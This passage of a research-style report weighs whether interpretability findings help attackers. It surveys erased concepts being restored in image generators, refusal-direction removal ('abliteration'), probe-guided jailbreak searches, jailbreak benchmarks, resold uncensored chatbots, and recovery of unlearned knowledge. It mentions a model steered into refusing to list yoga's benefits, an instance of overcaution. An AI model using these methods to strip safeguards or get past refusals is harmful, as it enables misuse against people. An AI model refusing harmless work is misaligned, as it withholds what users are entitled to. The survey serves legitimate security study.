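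In a fair test, both groups of attackers have the same model, time and computing power, and the group without the findings uses the best alternative. Comparing an informed attack with a plain request would exaggerate the uplift, because few determined attackers stop at a plain request. The best alternative may not involve latent space. In the tests by Williams and colleagues, the most faithful pictures came from a method in which an AI model looked at pictures and revised the prompt. For someone who only wants a forbidden output, the best alternative may be an open-weight model that no longer refuses. The findings can also provide uplift by letting an attacker succeed equally often with fewer attempts.

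Defenders can gain from the same knowledge. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe could identify malicious prompts with 90–95% accuracy from the geometry of their activations. That figure alone doesn't establish S(1, 1), since attackers may change their prompts once they know about the probe. The balance also depends on who controls the model, because a company can add a new probe to its hosted service but not to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

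### Access, optimisation and understanding

Attack studies often combine three advantages that are easy to confuse. Access is the ability to read or change a model's internals. Optimisation is an automated search that keeps altering an input to improve a score. Understanding is knowing what a direction or feature represents well enough to predict the effect of changing it. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues used all three in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2022). They searched an image generator's latent space for patterns that fooled a classifier, then used those patterns to diagnose the classifier's mistakes, such as taking a bee for a fly when a traffic light was in the picture.

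An attacker can have one advantage without the others. A program with white-box access can follow gradients towards a better prompt even if nobody can interpret any of the model's features. Optimisation can also work from outputs alone, although *ContextBench* (2025) notes that such methods can't directly target a chosen activation. The experiment by Tigges and colleagues with neuron descriptions showed that understanding no longer has to come from a human.

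Suppose a developer doesn't want its image generator to draw airplanes. The table describes four hypothetical ways in which a user gets one anyway.

| What the user does | Access | Optimisation | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads the model and runs it without the filter that blocks airplanes | Yes | No | No |
| Downloads the model and has a program alter a prompt until an airplane appears; nobody can explain why the prompt works | Yes | Yes | No |
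| Reads a paper on how the model represents airplanes and writes a successful prompt for the hosted version by hand | No | No | Yes |
| Runs a search on a surrogate, aiming for an airplane direction that researchers have published, and the prompt also works on the hosted model | Surrogate only | Yes | Yes |

A user can leave out the filter without knowing anything about latent space, so this case counts against releasing the weights, not against interpretability. The same is true of the unexplained prompt, because the program that found it needed gradients, which anyone with the weights can compute whether or not researchers have found readable directions in the model.

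The handwritten prompt counts against interpretability if the user would not have found it as easily without the paper. The surrogate search is harder to judge because the user also had a similar open model and an automated search, in addition to the published direction. Isolating the direction's effect would require repeating the search on the same surrogate with the same number of attempts, but scoring each prompt only by whether the finished picture contains an airplane. If this search succeeds as often on the hosted model as the original did, the published direction gave the user no uplift.

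## Evidence from image generators with erased concepts

Image generators with erased concepts allow an unusually clean test of these premises. Researchers know which concept the safeguard should block, and they can inspect the weights that contain the safeguard and count how often the concept returns. M-ErasureBench, a benchmark by Weng and colleagues, measures how often this happens for ten everyday objects and three erasure methods (ESD, UCE and Receler).

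### How the three methods erase a concept

All three start from the concept's name. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) trains the denoiser to steer away from whatever the name refers to. At any step, the original denoiser can estimate the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the difference between the two estimates is the prompt's contribution. As Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) explain in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, ESD trains the edited model to respond to the concept's name with

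ε̂(zₜ, t) − η[ε̂(zₜ, t, c) − ε̂(zₜ, t)]

Here ε̂(zₜ, t) is the original model's estimate without a prompt, ε̂(zₜ, t, c) is its estimate with the concept's name as the prompt, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose one number in the estimate is 2 without a prompt and 5 with the prompt "airplane". The prompt adds 3, so with η = 1 the edited model learns to produce 2 − 3 = −1, which moves the picture away from airplanes.

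UCE (Unified Concept Editing) needs no training. It calculates new weights for the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt embedding reaches the picture. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, describe the calculation as a search for the change Δ to a weight matrix W that minimises

‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC⁎‖² + ‖(W + Δ)C₀ − WC₀‖²

C₁ contains the embeddings of the concepts to erase, C⁎ those of their substitutes, and C₀ those of concepts to keep. The first term makes the edited layer give the same output for "airplane" as the old layer gave for, say, "sky". The second keeps the output for "cat" the same. The problem has an exact solution, so the edit is quick.

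Receler fine-tunes a small number of parameters and adds adversarial training, with a program searching for prompts that bring the concept back.

### What M-ErasureBench found

Weng and colleagues erased each of ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. For each object, they ran five plain prompts with 30 random seeds each, making 150 pictures, and used an object detector to check whether the object appeared. It appeared in 96.1% of the pictures from the unedited model.

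Ring-A-Bell, an automated tool, generated the adversarial prompts. It starts from concept vectors, which are latent directions obtained by contrasting prompts with and without a concept. For the other tests, the researchers used reference pictures of the object to learn an embedding or recover a starting latent. They used either the erased model, which requires white-box access, or the unedited model as a surrogate. The table shows how often the erased object reappeared.

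| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on a surrogate | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Latent recovered with the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Latent recovered with a surrogate, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

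Erasure worked fairly well against plain prompts, although cars still appeared in 44–59% of pictures. Weng and colleagues suggest that cars are harder to suppress because they vary so much in appearance. Every method failed against latents recovered with white-box access.

The prompt used with a recovered latent made a large difference. With latents from the surrogate, replacing the empty prompt with the object's name lowered the rates to 39.5% for ESD, 34.7% for UCE and 28.0% for Receler. This makes sense if the safeguards act mainly on the link between a word and a picture, since an empty prompt gives them little to act on. Pham and colleagues had suspected this in 2023, when they compared erasure to a form of input filtering. Learned embeddings got around all seven methods they tested. For ten objects erased with ESD, a classifier recognised the object in 0.2% of pictures from ordinary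 prompts and 60.1% from learned embeddings, compared with 77.9% for the unedited model.

When Weng and colleagues recovered the latents with Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of 1.4, the object reappeared more often with ESD (89.9%) and Receler (90.5%), even though this surrogate was less similar to the target model. They suggest that the mismatch produced latents outside the regions where the erased model had learned to suppress the object. But the rate for UCE fell from 95.2% to 78.1%, which this explanation doesn't predict. A surrogate's similarity to its target is therefore a poor predictor of how well an attack will transfer.

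### From a concept vector to a working prompt

The adversarial prompts test the second premise most directly, because theirs is the only row that starts from an interpretable direction and ends with text that any user could type. The premise holds for ESD, where the prompts raised the reappearance rate by 40 percentage points, and for UCE, where they doubled it. A short prompt can't contain a picture, so an airplane that appears in response to one must come largely from what the model has learned.

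To support the third premise, the prompts must also work better than the attacker's best alternative. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what erased models retain, compares Ring-A-Bell with other ways of finding adversarial prompts, which M-ErasureBench doesn't do. It tests eight erasure methods, including ESD, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two rival tools, like Ring-A-Bell, need no access to the erased model, but they don't start from concept vectors. Two others use white-box access to the erased model to search for prompts. The table gives the average success rate over the eight methods, taking the better tool of each pair. Its last column covers latents recovered from pictures, not prompts.

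| Erased object | Rival tools without access | Ring-A-Bell | Searches on the erased model | Recovered latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 10.5% | 21.5% | 49.8% | 89.5% |
| Garbage truck | 7.8% | 15.5% | 39.3% | 79.3% |
| Parachute | 8.8% | 9.5% | 56.8% | 88.5% |
| Tench (a fish) | 5.5% | 5.3% | 32.3% | 75.0% |

For an attacker who can't inspect the erased model, the concept vector may raise the success rate by about 8–11 percentage points on churches and garbage trucks, and by almost nothing on parachutes and tench. This estimate is rough because the tools also differ in other ways. Judging by these tests, an attacker who has the erased model's weights would do much better with a gradient search than with the concept vector.

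An attacker who wants a picture of a church can download the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The experiments are informative about cases where a company erases a concept from a private model and never releases the original, but they only simulate such cases.

Comparing attack success rates across papers is risky, and differences within one paper are more trustworthy than absolute rates. Xiang and colleagues report that Ring-A-Bell succeeded 14% of the time on churches erased with ESD. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a more robust erasure method, reports 58% for the same tool, object and erasure method on the same version of Stable Diffusion.

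### Whether the pictures supply the concept

The highest rates in M-ErasureBench come from learned embeddings and recovered latents, which both start from a picture of the object. When the object reappears, it may have come from that picture rather than from the model.

For recovered latents, this is a serious objection. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting latent has as many numbers as the compressed image, so it has room for the whole picture. Imagine a useless denoiser that always estimates zero noise. Running the usual process backwards from an image latent z₀ then only multiplies it by a constant, and running it forwards again divides by the same constant:

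z_T = a z₀,  z_T / a = z₀

The picture comes back perfectly, although the denoiser has learned nothing about airplanes or anything else.

Xiang and colleagues recovered latents using a denoiser with random weights, which had not been trained on any images, and it still produced recognisable versions of the original images. A recognisable image is therefore not enough to show that a model retains information about an object that was erased from it.

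They looked for a sign that would separate the two cases and found one in the latent's energy, the sum of its squared values. When a model adds noise in the ordinary way, the average energy at step t is

ᾱₜ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱₜ)D

D is the number of values in the latent, 16,384 in this model, and ᾱₜ falls from 1 for the clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. A proper starting latent should therefore have an energy of about 16,384. The energy would shrink towards zero with the useless denoiser above, and it dropped far below the expected level with the random denoiser.

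Xiang and colleagues changed their method to penalise latents with too little energy. After this change, the random denoiser no longer produced a face that a detector could match to the original person in three example portraits. The erased models still returned the objects in 75–90% of cases (last column of the table above). This is fairly good evidence that the erased models retain visual knowledge of the objects. It isn't conclusive, because a latent can have the right total energy and still carry much of the picture's layout.

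Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, reasoning that if erasure had removed parachutes from a model, only a very unusual starting latent would make it draw one. For nine erasure methods, they measured how far the latents recovered from pictures of the erased concept differed from ordinary random noise, and divided this by the same measurement for unrelated pictures. A ratio of 1 means that the latents for the erased concept are no more unusual than those for unrelated pictures. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many were close to those of the unedited model. They also found at least ten distinct latents for each picture they tested for this, so blocking one latent would not have stopped the model from generating that picture.

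They also report a result that weakens their case. They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, recovered a latent from the shuffled picture and generated a picture from that latent. After they put the squares back in order, CLIP's similarity score for "church" was only 10% lower than for the original. No one would expect a model to have learned about shuffled churches, so the recovery process must be able to reproduce some content that the model doesn't know. However, the shuffled picture was reconstructed less accurately and needed a less typical latent, and a classifier's confidence that it showed a church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. The method can therefore distinguish familiar pictures from strange ones to some extent, but it can't show exactly how much of a reconstruction comes from the model.

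The objection is weaker for learned embeddings. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an embedding for one new word has 768 numbers, far fewer than a latent, and it has to work with fresh random noise each time, so it can't store the layout of a particular picture. Pham and colleagues also tested whether an embedding could introduce a concept a model had never learned. They trained two small models on handwritten digits and left one digit out of the second model's training data. Learned embeddings worked significantly worse for the missing digit and, in Stable Diffusion, for concepts that its training data probably lacked.

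M-ErasureBench also reports that, for ESD, embeddings learned on the erased model brought the object back 91.1% of the time, compared with 41.2% for embeddings learned on the surrogate. If the reference pictures had supplied everything needed to restore the object, the choice of model should have mattered less. The gap suggests that a learned embedding works by locating something the erased model still contains.

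These two attacks give the dual-use claim little support, even if erased models retain every concept in full, because they don't depend on interpretable directions. The attacker also needs pictures of the object and a way to submit something other than text. With a recovered latent and an empty prompt, the model produces a near copy of a picture the attacker already has. The results are a stronger argument against relying on erasure in models with public weights than against publishing interpretability research.

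### What Receler's resistance shows

Ring-A-Bell's prompts restored erased objects in models treated with Receler no more often than plain prompts did, so a known concept vector does not always lead to a working prompt. The result also bears on the fourth premise, because the defence required only anticipating adversarial prompts and training against them, not a better map of latent space.

However, the rates varied widely between objects. Adversarial prompts never brought back a cat, a deer or a horse, but they brought back automobiles 78.9% of the time, up from 50.7% with plain prompts. Excluding automobiles, the average was lower with adversarial prompts (7.7%) than with plain ones (11.0%). A company that checked only the overall average could miss that its safeguard had failed for one concept.

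Receler's resistance also depends on the attack. When Li and colleagues used Receler to erase churches, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 36% of the time, and two searches that used the erased model succeeded 56% and 50% of the time. Adversarial training seems to protect best against inputs that resemble those used in training. In M-ErasureBench, some of the protection extended to learned embeddings, which brought back birds only 18% of the time but dogs 92%. Almost none extended to latents recovered with white-box access, which brought back erased concepts 94.4% of the time.

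### Newer methods and newer generators

Several erasure methods from 2026 explicitly use latent geometry. Li and colleagues argue that erasing a single word often fails because the model represents related words close together, and the chosen word may lie far from the centre of the group. Their method, AEGIS, searches for an embedding near the centre and uses it to guide the erasure. After AEGIS erased churches, the two searches on the erased model succeeded 28% and 6% of the time, and Ring-A-Bell 8%. AEGIS damaged other images about as much as Receler did, by a standard measure of image quality. One older method stopped Ring-A-Bell completely but did far more damage.

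In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, halving the weights that carry the prompt into the picture had almost no effect on the cats that an image generator drew. Rotating all the neurons in a layer together changed what the model drew for "cat" but left the pictures coherent, while rotating each neuron separately ruined them. The researchers concluded that the concept depends mainly on the neurons' directions, and designed an erasure method that rotates whole layers and can erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds.

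Erasing a concept's name more thoroughly doesn't guarantee resistance to attack. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to spare closely related concepts, such as other painters when the erased concept is Van Gogh. In a robustness test on a model with nudity erased, the test prompts produced nudity 8% of the time before any attack. A search for adversarial prompts with access to the erased model raised this to 83%, compared with 92% for both ESD and UCE. Learned embeddings succeeded only 20% of the time, so a method can resist embeddings fairly well and still be vulnerable to prompts, the reverse of Receler's pattern in M-ErasureBench.

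STEREO, a 2025 method built to withstand attacks, did much better in the same tests, with rates of 8% for prompts and 4% for embeddings. But it changed unrelated pictures far more, scoring 139 on a measure of damage, compared with 1.4 for the new method. STEREO also resisted prompts in the tests by Xiang and colleagues, where no prompt tool brought back any of the four objects more than 10% of the time. Recovered latents still brought them back 66–80% of the time. Newer methods have therefore made adversarial prompts less effective, sometimes while doing much more damage to other pictures, but this doesn't show that the underlying concept is gone.

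Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The results change with version 2.1, which has a different text encoder and training data. When churches were the erased concept, Ring-A-Bell's success rate rose from 8% to 24% against AEGIS and from 36% to 42% against Receler. Li and colleagues suspect that the newer model's concepts are more entangled and so harder to remove cleanly.

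FLUX, a more recent family of generators, uses a transformer in place of the U-Net. In a preliminary study, Chatthee and colleagues erased a politician, an artist's style and a cartoon character from a FLUX model. The erased concept remained detectable in 33% of pictures with UCE, 1% with their own method and none with ESD, although ESD did by far the most damage to other concepts. The study did not measure resistance to attack. Xiang and colleagues report that recovered latents can bring back erased concepts in more than one diffusion architecture, but recovering them requires pictures of the concept, not an interpretable direction. The results from Stable Diffusion therefore don't show whether a concept vector leads to a working prompt on a newer generator.

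## Evidence from language models trained to refuse

Attacking a chatbot usually means stopping it from refusing to give information it could easily give, whereas attacking an image generator with an erased concept means bringing that concept back. Researchers know a good deal about how refusal shows up in a language model's activations. In 2026, one team ran the same automated prompt search with and without that knowledge, which comes close to measuring marginal uplift directly.

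### The refusal direction

The best-known finding about refusal comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They built a difference-in-means direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. When they removed this direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

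The first premise therefore holds well for refusal in these models, since changing one direction switched the safeguard off or on. It is less clear what the direction represents, and Arditi and colleagues point out that it could be "harm" or "danger", which would lead the model to refuse.

Anyone who has the weights can make the removal permanent by editing them, a technique now called abliteration. Arditi and colleagues did this to a model with 70 billion parameters for less than $5 of computing power. The edited models did about as well as the originals on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, but consistently worse on a test of truthfulness. The researchers thought their method only "marginally lowers the bar" for misuse, because fine-tuning could already remove refusal. The Combating Terrorism Center puts the cost of fine-tuning a model of the same size at less than $200. The edit is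 cheaper and needs no examples of harmful answers, but $200 would have stopped few people who can run such a large model.

Adversarial prompts sometimes worked as well as the edit or better. Arditi and colleagues compared the edit with a program that searches for a separate prompt for each harmful request, without using an interpretable direction. On Qwen 7B, the edit succeeded on 79.2% of requests and the prompt search on 79.5%. On Llama-2 7B, the edit succeeded on 22.6% and the search on 34.5%. The edit's success rate on Llama-2 7B rose to 79.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. Anyone running the model on their own computer can also leave it out.

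In one experiment, they took a string that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests and added it to 128 such requests. The activations' component along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. Text alone can therefore suppress the refusal direction, which supports the second premise. However, the experiment covers only one string and one small model. It explains why a known prompt works, but does not show that knowing the direction makes such prompts easier to find.

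### Later work on refusal

Later researchers found that one direction is too simple a description. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many directions can control refusal in the same model. They form a cone, which contains every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions and none of the λ values is negative. Any direction in the cone works as a refusal direction. The paper found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

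Models also decline requests for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of dangerous requests, questions with missing information and requests that assume the model has a body. Each kind has its own direction, and a typical pair has a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, where 1 means identical directions. Yet adding any of these directions made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing the direction for safety refusals had a narrower effect, as the model stopped refusing most dangerous requests but still declined roughly 30–50% of the requests in several categories unrelated to safety.

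A model may also represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, describes a 2025 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues found one direction for each. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions separate in certain layers of models from five families. Some defences use the harmfulness signal that remains after a jailbreak. The separation also means that an attacker's probe, if trained on harmful and harmless prompts, may measure harmfulness instead of refusal. A prompt could then score as less harmful without being any less likely to be refused.

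A description of how a model refuses can also become inaccurate when someone modifies the model. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied two Llama models after compression. Storing the weights with less precision left the refusal direction in the same place, but pruning, which sets some weights to zero, usually moved it. They link this movement to a loss of safety, but their evidence is mixed. Of two pruned versions of Llama 3, the one whose direction stayed in place was vulnerable to more attacks.

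### One search with and without a probe

Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, tested whether a refusal probe helps an attacker find adversarial prompts. They used an existing program that tries many variations of a handwritten jailbreak and keeps the ones that score best. The original version bases the score on the model's output, while the new version uses a probe that estimates, from activations partway through the model, how likely the model is to refuse. Both versions had the same starting prompt, the same 100 harmful requests and the same limit on attempts. An AI judge decided whether each attack had succeeded, and agreed with a human on 98 of 100 sampled answers.

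The researchers tried several probes on each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and Qwen-3.6-27B. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | 3 billion | 4 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt, no search | 34% | 4% | 0% |
| Search without a probe | 100% | 87% | 89% |
| Search with the best probe | 100% | 96% | 82% |
| Search with a probe, full range | 92–100% | 82–96% | 28–82% |
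| Search for prompts the probe expects the model to refuse | 90–99% | 89–92% | Not reported |

The best probe changed the success rate by 0, +9 and −7 percentage points compared with the search without a probe. With only 100 requests, a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance. The 9-point gain comes from the best of eight probes. The average over all eight was 89%, only 2 points better than the search without a probe. The 4-billion-parameter model is also an unusual target, since Alibaba designed the Qwen3Guard series to check whether text is safe, not to chat.

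The last row of the table is a control in which Collu and colleagues reversed the score, so that the program kept the prompts the probe rated most likely to be refused. This should have ruined the search if the probe had been guiding it, but the search still succeeded about 90% of the time or more on both small models. The probe therefore contributed little to the success on these models, which came mostly from trying many variations, as Collu and colleagues also conclude.

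They report no reversed search for the largest model, where the probe seems to have mattered more. The two worst probes led to success rates of 28% and 32%, while the other four led to 73–82%. Since only the probe differed, the better ones must have given the program useful information. Even so, none matched the 89% the program achieved without a probe.

A probe's accuracy did not reliably predict its usefulness. On each model, the best probes from the first half of the layers distinguished requests that a model should refuse from harmless ones with more than 99% accuracy. But on the largest model, a probe with 99.5% accuracy led to a success rate of 73%, while one with 96.7% accuracy led to 82%. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the two least accurate of the eight probes, at about 89%, gave the two highest success rates. This may be because the probes were trained on ordinary requests, while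 the search produces strange ones. The labels may also have contributed, because they recorded whether a model should refuse a request, and models differ in what they actually refuse. A probe could therefore score well by detecting harmful topics.

### Time saved and time spent

A probe could still provide uplift by saving computation, because the program can score a prompt without running the whole model. Producing and scoring the candidates in each round took about half as long on the small models. On the largest model, the useful probes cut this time by 60–72%, from 17.4 seconds to 4.8–7.1 seconds.

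Those savings cover only part of the attack, because the program also has to generate full answers and have them judged. The total time is roughly

number of rounds × (scoring time + other time)

On the largest model, the search without a probe took an average of 19.6 rounds and 868 seconds in total. Each round took 17.4 seconds for scoring and about 26.8 seconds for other work. The fastest search with a probe cut scoring to 4.8 seconds per round, a 72% reduction, but the other work took about as long as before and the search needed 23.3 rounds. The total was therefore 754 seconds, 13% less than without a probe.

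Across all six probes, the average total ranged from 754 to 1,176 seconds. Individual attacks varied so much that Collu and colleagues found no significant difference between the searches with and without a probe. On the smallest model, the average rose from 43 seconds without a probe to between 45 and 69 with one. These totals exclude the time needed to build the probe. Training it required about 7,000 labelled prompts, but an attacker would have to do this only once for each model.

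This experiment gives the third premise little support, but it tested only one kind of search and used interpretability crudely, by reducing the model's latent space to a single number. An attacker who understood in more detail why a model refused might gain more.

### From a surrogate to another model

An attacker can't train a probe on a closed model, so success on a surrogate matters only if the prompts also work on other models. Collu and colleagues tested the prompts they had found on each model against the other two.

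| Prompts found on | Tried on | Without a probe | With a probe | Probes that did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 4 billion | 34% | 17–49% | 2 of 8 |
| 3 billion | 27 billion | 15% | 7–30% | 2 of 8 |
| 4 billion | 3 billion | 61% | 41–81% | 5 of 8 |
| 4 billion | 27 billion | 15% | 10–38% | 7 of 8 |
| 27 billion | 3 billion | 66% | 32–74% | 2 of 6 |
| 27 billion | 4 billion | 27% | 4–50% | 3 of 6 |

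The probe-guided prompts did better in 21 of the 44 comparisons, about as often as expected by chance. Some results were very low. For example, one set of prompts from the largest model worked 32% of the time on the smallest, slightly less often than the starting prompt with no search.

The fourth row is the best evidence of uplift in the study. A realistic attacker would probably study a small model and attack a larger one, and in this row seven of the eight probes improved the result, in one case from 15% to 38%. But both models come from the Qwen family. When the surrogate was the Llama model, only two of the eight probes helped against the same target. An attacker who tried prompts from several probes might still benefit, if the failed attempts did not get their account banned.

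All three targets were open-weight models without external filters. The study therefore doesn't show whether a probe would help against a commercial service.

### Attacks that need no view of the inside

Uplift also depends on what attackers can do with prompts alone. In October 2026, MLCommons, which develops tests for AI systems, published *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The attacker could not see inside the models and had one attempt at each prompt. The results cover 11 techniques.

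Averaged across models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbreaks. In the three smaller models, the share rose by about 21 percentage points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Those larger models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them, or failed to understand the rewritten requests. The automated judge may also have misclassified some answers. The attacks had the most effect on topics where models usually give the fewest unsafe answers. For violent crimes, the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

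The exact percentages are unreliable. In a comparison with human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The second error rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers, even if all were safe, and it flagged only 18.65%. The answers used to check the judge were probably harder to assess than most.

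Some attacks require almost no skill. In a pilot study published by the Combating Terrorism Center, Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models and found that changing the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes an earlier US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's models complied with 95–100% of harmful requests when testers used publicly available jailbreaks, compared with 5–12% for American models. Knowledge of latent space can add at most 5 percentage points to an attack that already works 95% of the time, so it can greatly increase success only against well-defended models.

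The best-defended models tend to be closed, and people have jailbroken many of them without any published use of their latent space. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on many different harmful requests. For biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

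More recent tests show the same wide range. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and used a program to send thousands of automated questions and prompts to another system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably breaking each of four leading models and finds that it varies more than a hundredfold. Attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak found for less than an estimated $14,000.

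Open-weight models have generally been easier to attack than closed ones. Davies, who leads the UK institute's team of attackers, estimated in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that they were 15 times easier to compromise. The gap may be narrowing for some kinds of attack. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried to hijack GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, while it was working as an agent, none of the publicly available attacks succeeded. The model also held out longer than other open-weight models against testers who kept adapting their attacks, but not as long as closed American models.

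For the strongest closed models, the time or money needed for a successful attack is a better measure of uplift than the success rate. These evaluations don't show whether interpretability findings would reduce that time or money, because none of them compares attackers who have the findings with attackers who don't.

### Misuse outside the laboratory

The clearest practical result of research on refusal is the spread of edited models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". The tags don't show how each model lost its safeguards, and some probably lost them through fine-tuning. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. The Combating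 Terrorism Center reports that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, so the technique has now been used on a larger model than those Arditi and colleagues studied.

In this case, interpretability research gave people a new way to misuse models, but the method changes the weights and uses no adversarial prompt. The case is evidence about the risks of combining published findings with downloadable weights.

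Criminals also sell access to models that other people have prepared. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* describes Luciferus, an uncensored AI service that a seller advertised on a hacking forum. Markovic's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026) reports that paying subscribers can use it to generate malware. The seller offers the service as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude.

Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reports on an investigation of another service, Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot that its operators market to cybercriminals. The investigators found that it was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, a closed model. This is a real case of people getting around a company's safeguards to misuse its model, but nothing publicly known about it suggests that they studied a latent space to do so.

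The most serious cases concern violence. The Combating Terrorism Center cites a database of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. The cases involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. The center does not connect any of them to analysis of a model's latent space.

People have misused edited models and jailbroken access to a closed model, but there is no documented case of an attacker using latent analysis to write an adversarial prompt. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because an investigator who recovers a prompt usually can't tell whether its author studied a surrogate model's activations, ran an automated search or copied it from a forum. People who sell jailbroken access also have good reason to keep their methods secret.

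## What access to latent spaces reveals about a model's contents

Some people may want to find out what a model contains, whether or not they can make it misbehave. They may want knowledge its developers tried to remove, examples from its training data, the private text encoded in a stored vector, or the model's parameters. Researchers have recovered some of each. They usually needed access to vectors or outputs, but rarely needed to know what any direction in latent space meant.

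### Knowledge that developers tried to remove

Unlearning is further training meant to make a language model forget a topic, much as concept erasure is meant to do for image generators. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With white-box access, they learned an embedding and attached it to 55 questions about the books. The optimisation did not use the correct answers.

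| Model and method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, one try | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one try | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, two methods that read intermediate layers | 7.2% and 9.0% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, learned embedding | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, learned embedding and random samples | 38.2% |

The learned embedding seems to restore nearly everything partly because the attack got 20 tries at each question and needed only one correct answer, while the original model got a single try. Some of the extra correct answers may be lucky guesses. But an embedding trained on a quarter of the questions still scored 28.6% on the others, so the embedding did not supply the answers itself.

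Random sampling did almost as well without looking at any activations. The two weakest methods are the closest to interpretability research. They build on the logit lens, which converts activations from earlier layers into words as if they came from the last layer. Reading the model's internals helped a little when Schwinn and colleagues improved their own attack by also decoding text from intermediate layers, but none of these methods required identifying a "Harry Potter" direction.

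Later work suggests that unlearning usually hides knowledge rather than removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which unlearned models output forgotten information when someone rephrased a question or translated it into another language. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes research that found unlearning no more robust than ordinary safety training.

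Latent geometry may help to explain why knowledge that a model seems to have unlearned can return. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 57.6% on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks. A standard unlearning method lowered the score to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning the model on part of the forgotten material then raised its score on questions about the rest to 54.6%. The researchers had split the material so that one part revealed as little as possible about the other, so most of the recovered knowledge must have remained in the model.

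They found that unlearning mainly changes activations along the directions in which they already vary most, and that fine-tuning easily reverses those changes. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that fine-tuning undoes is about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

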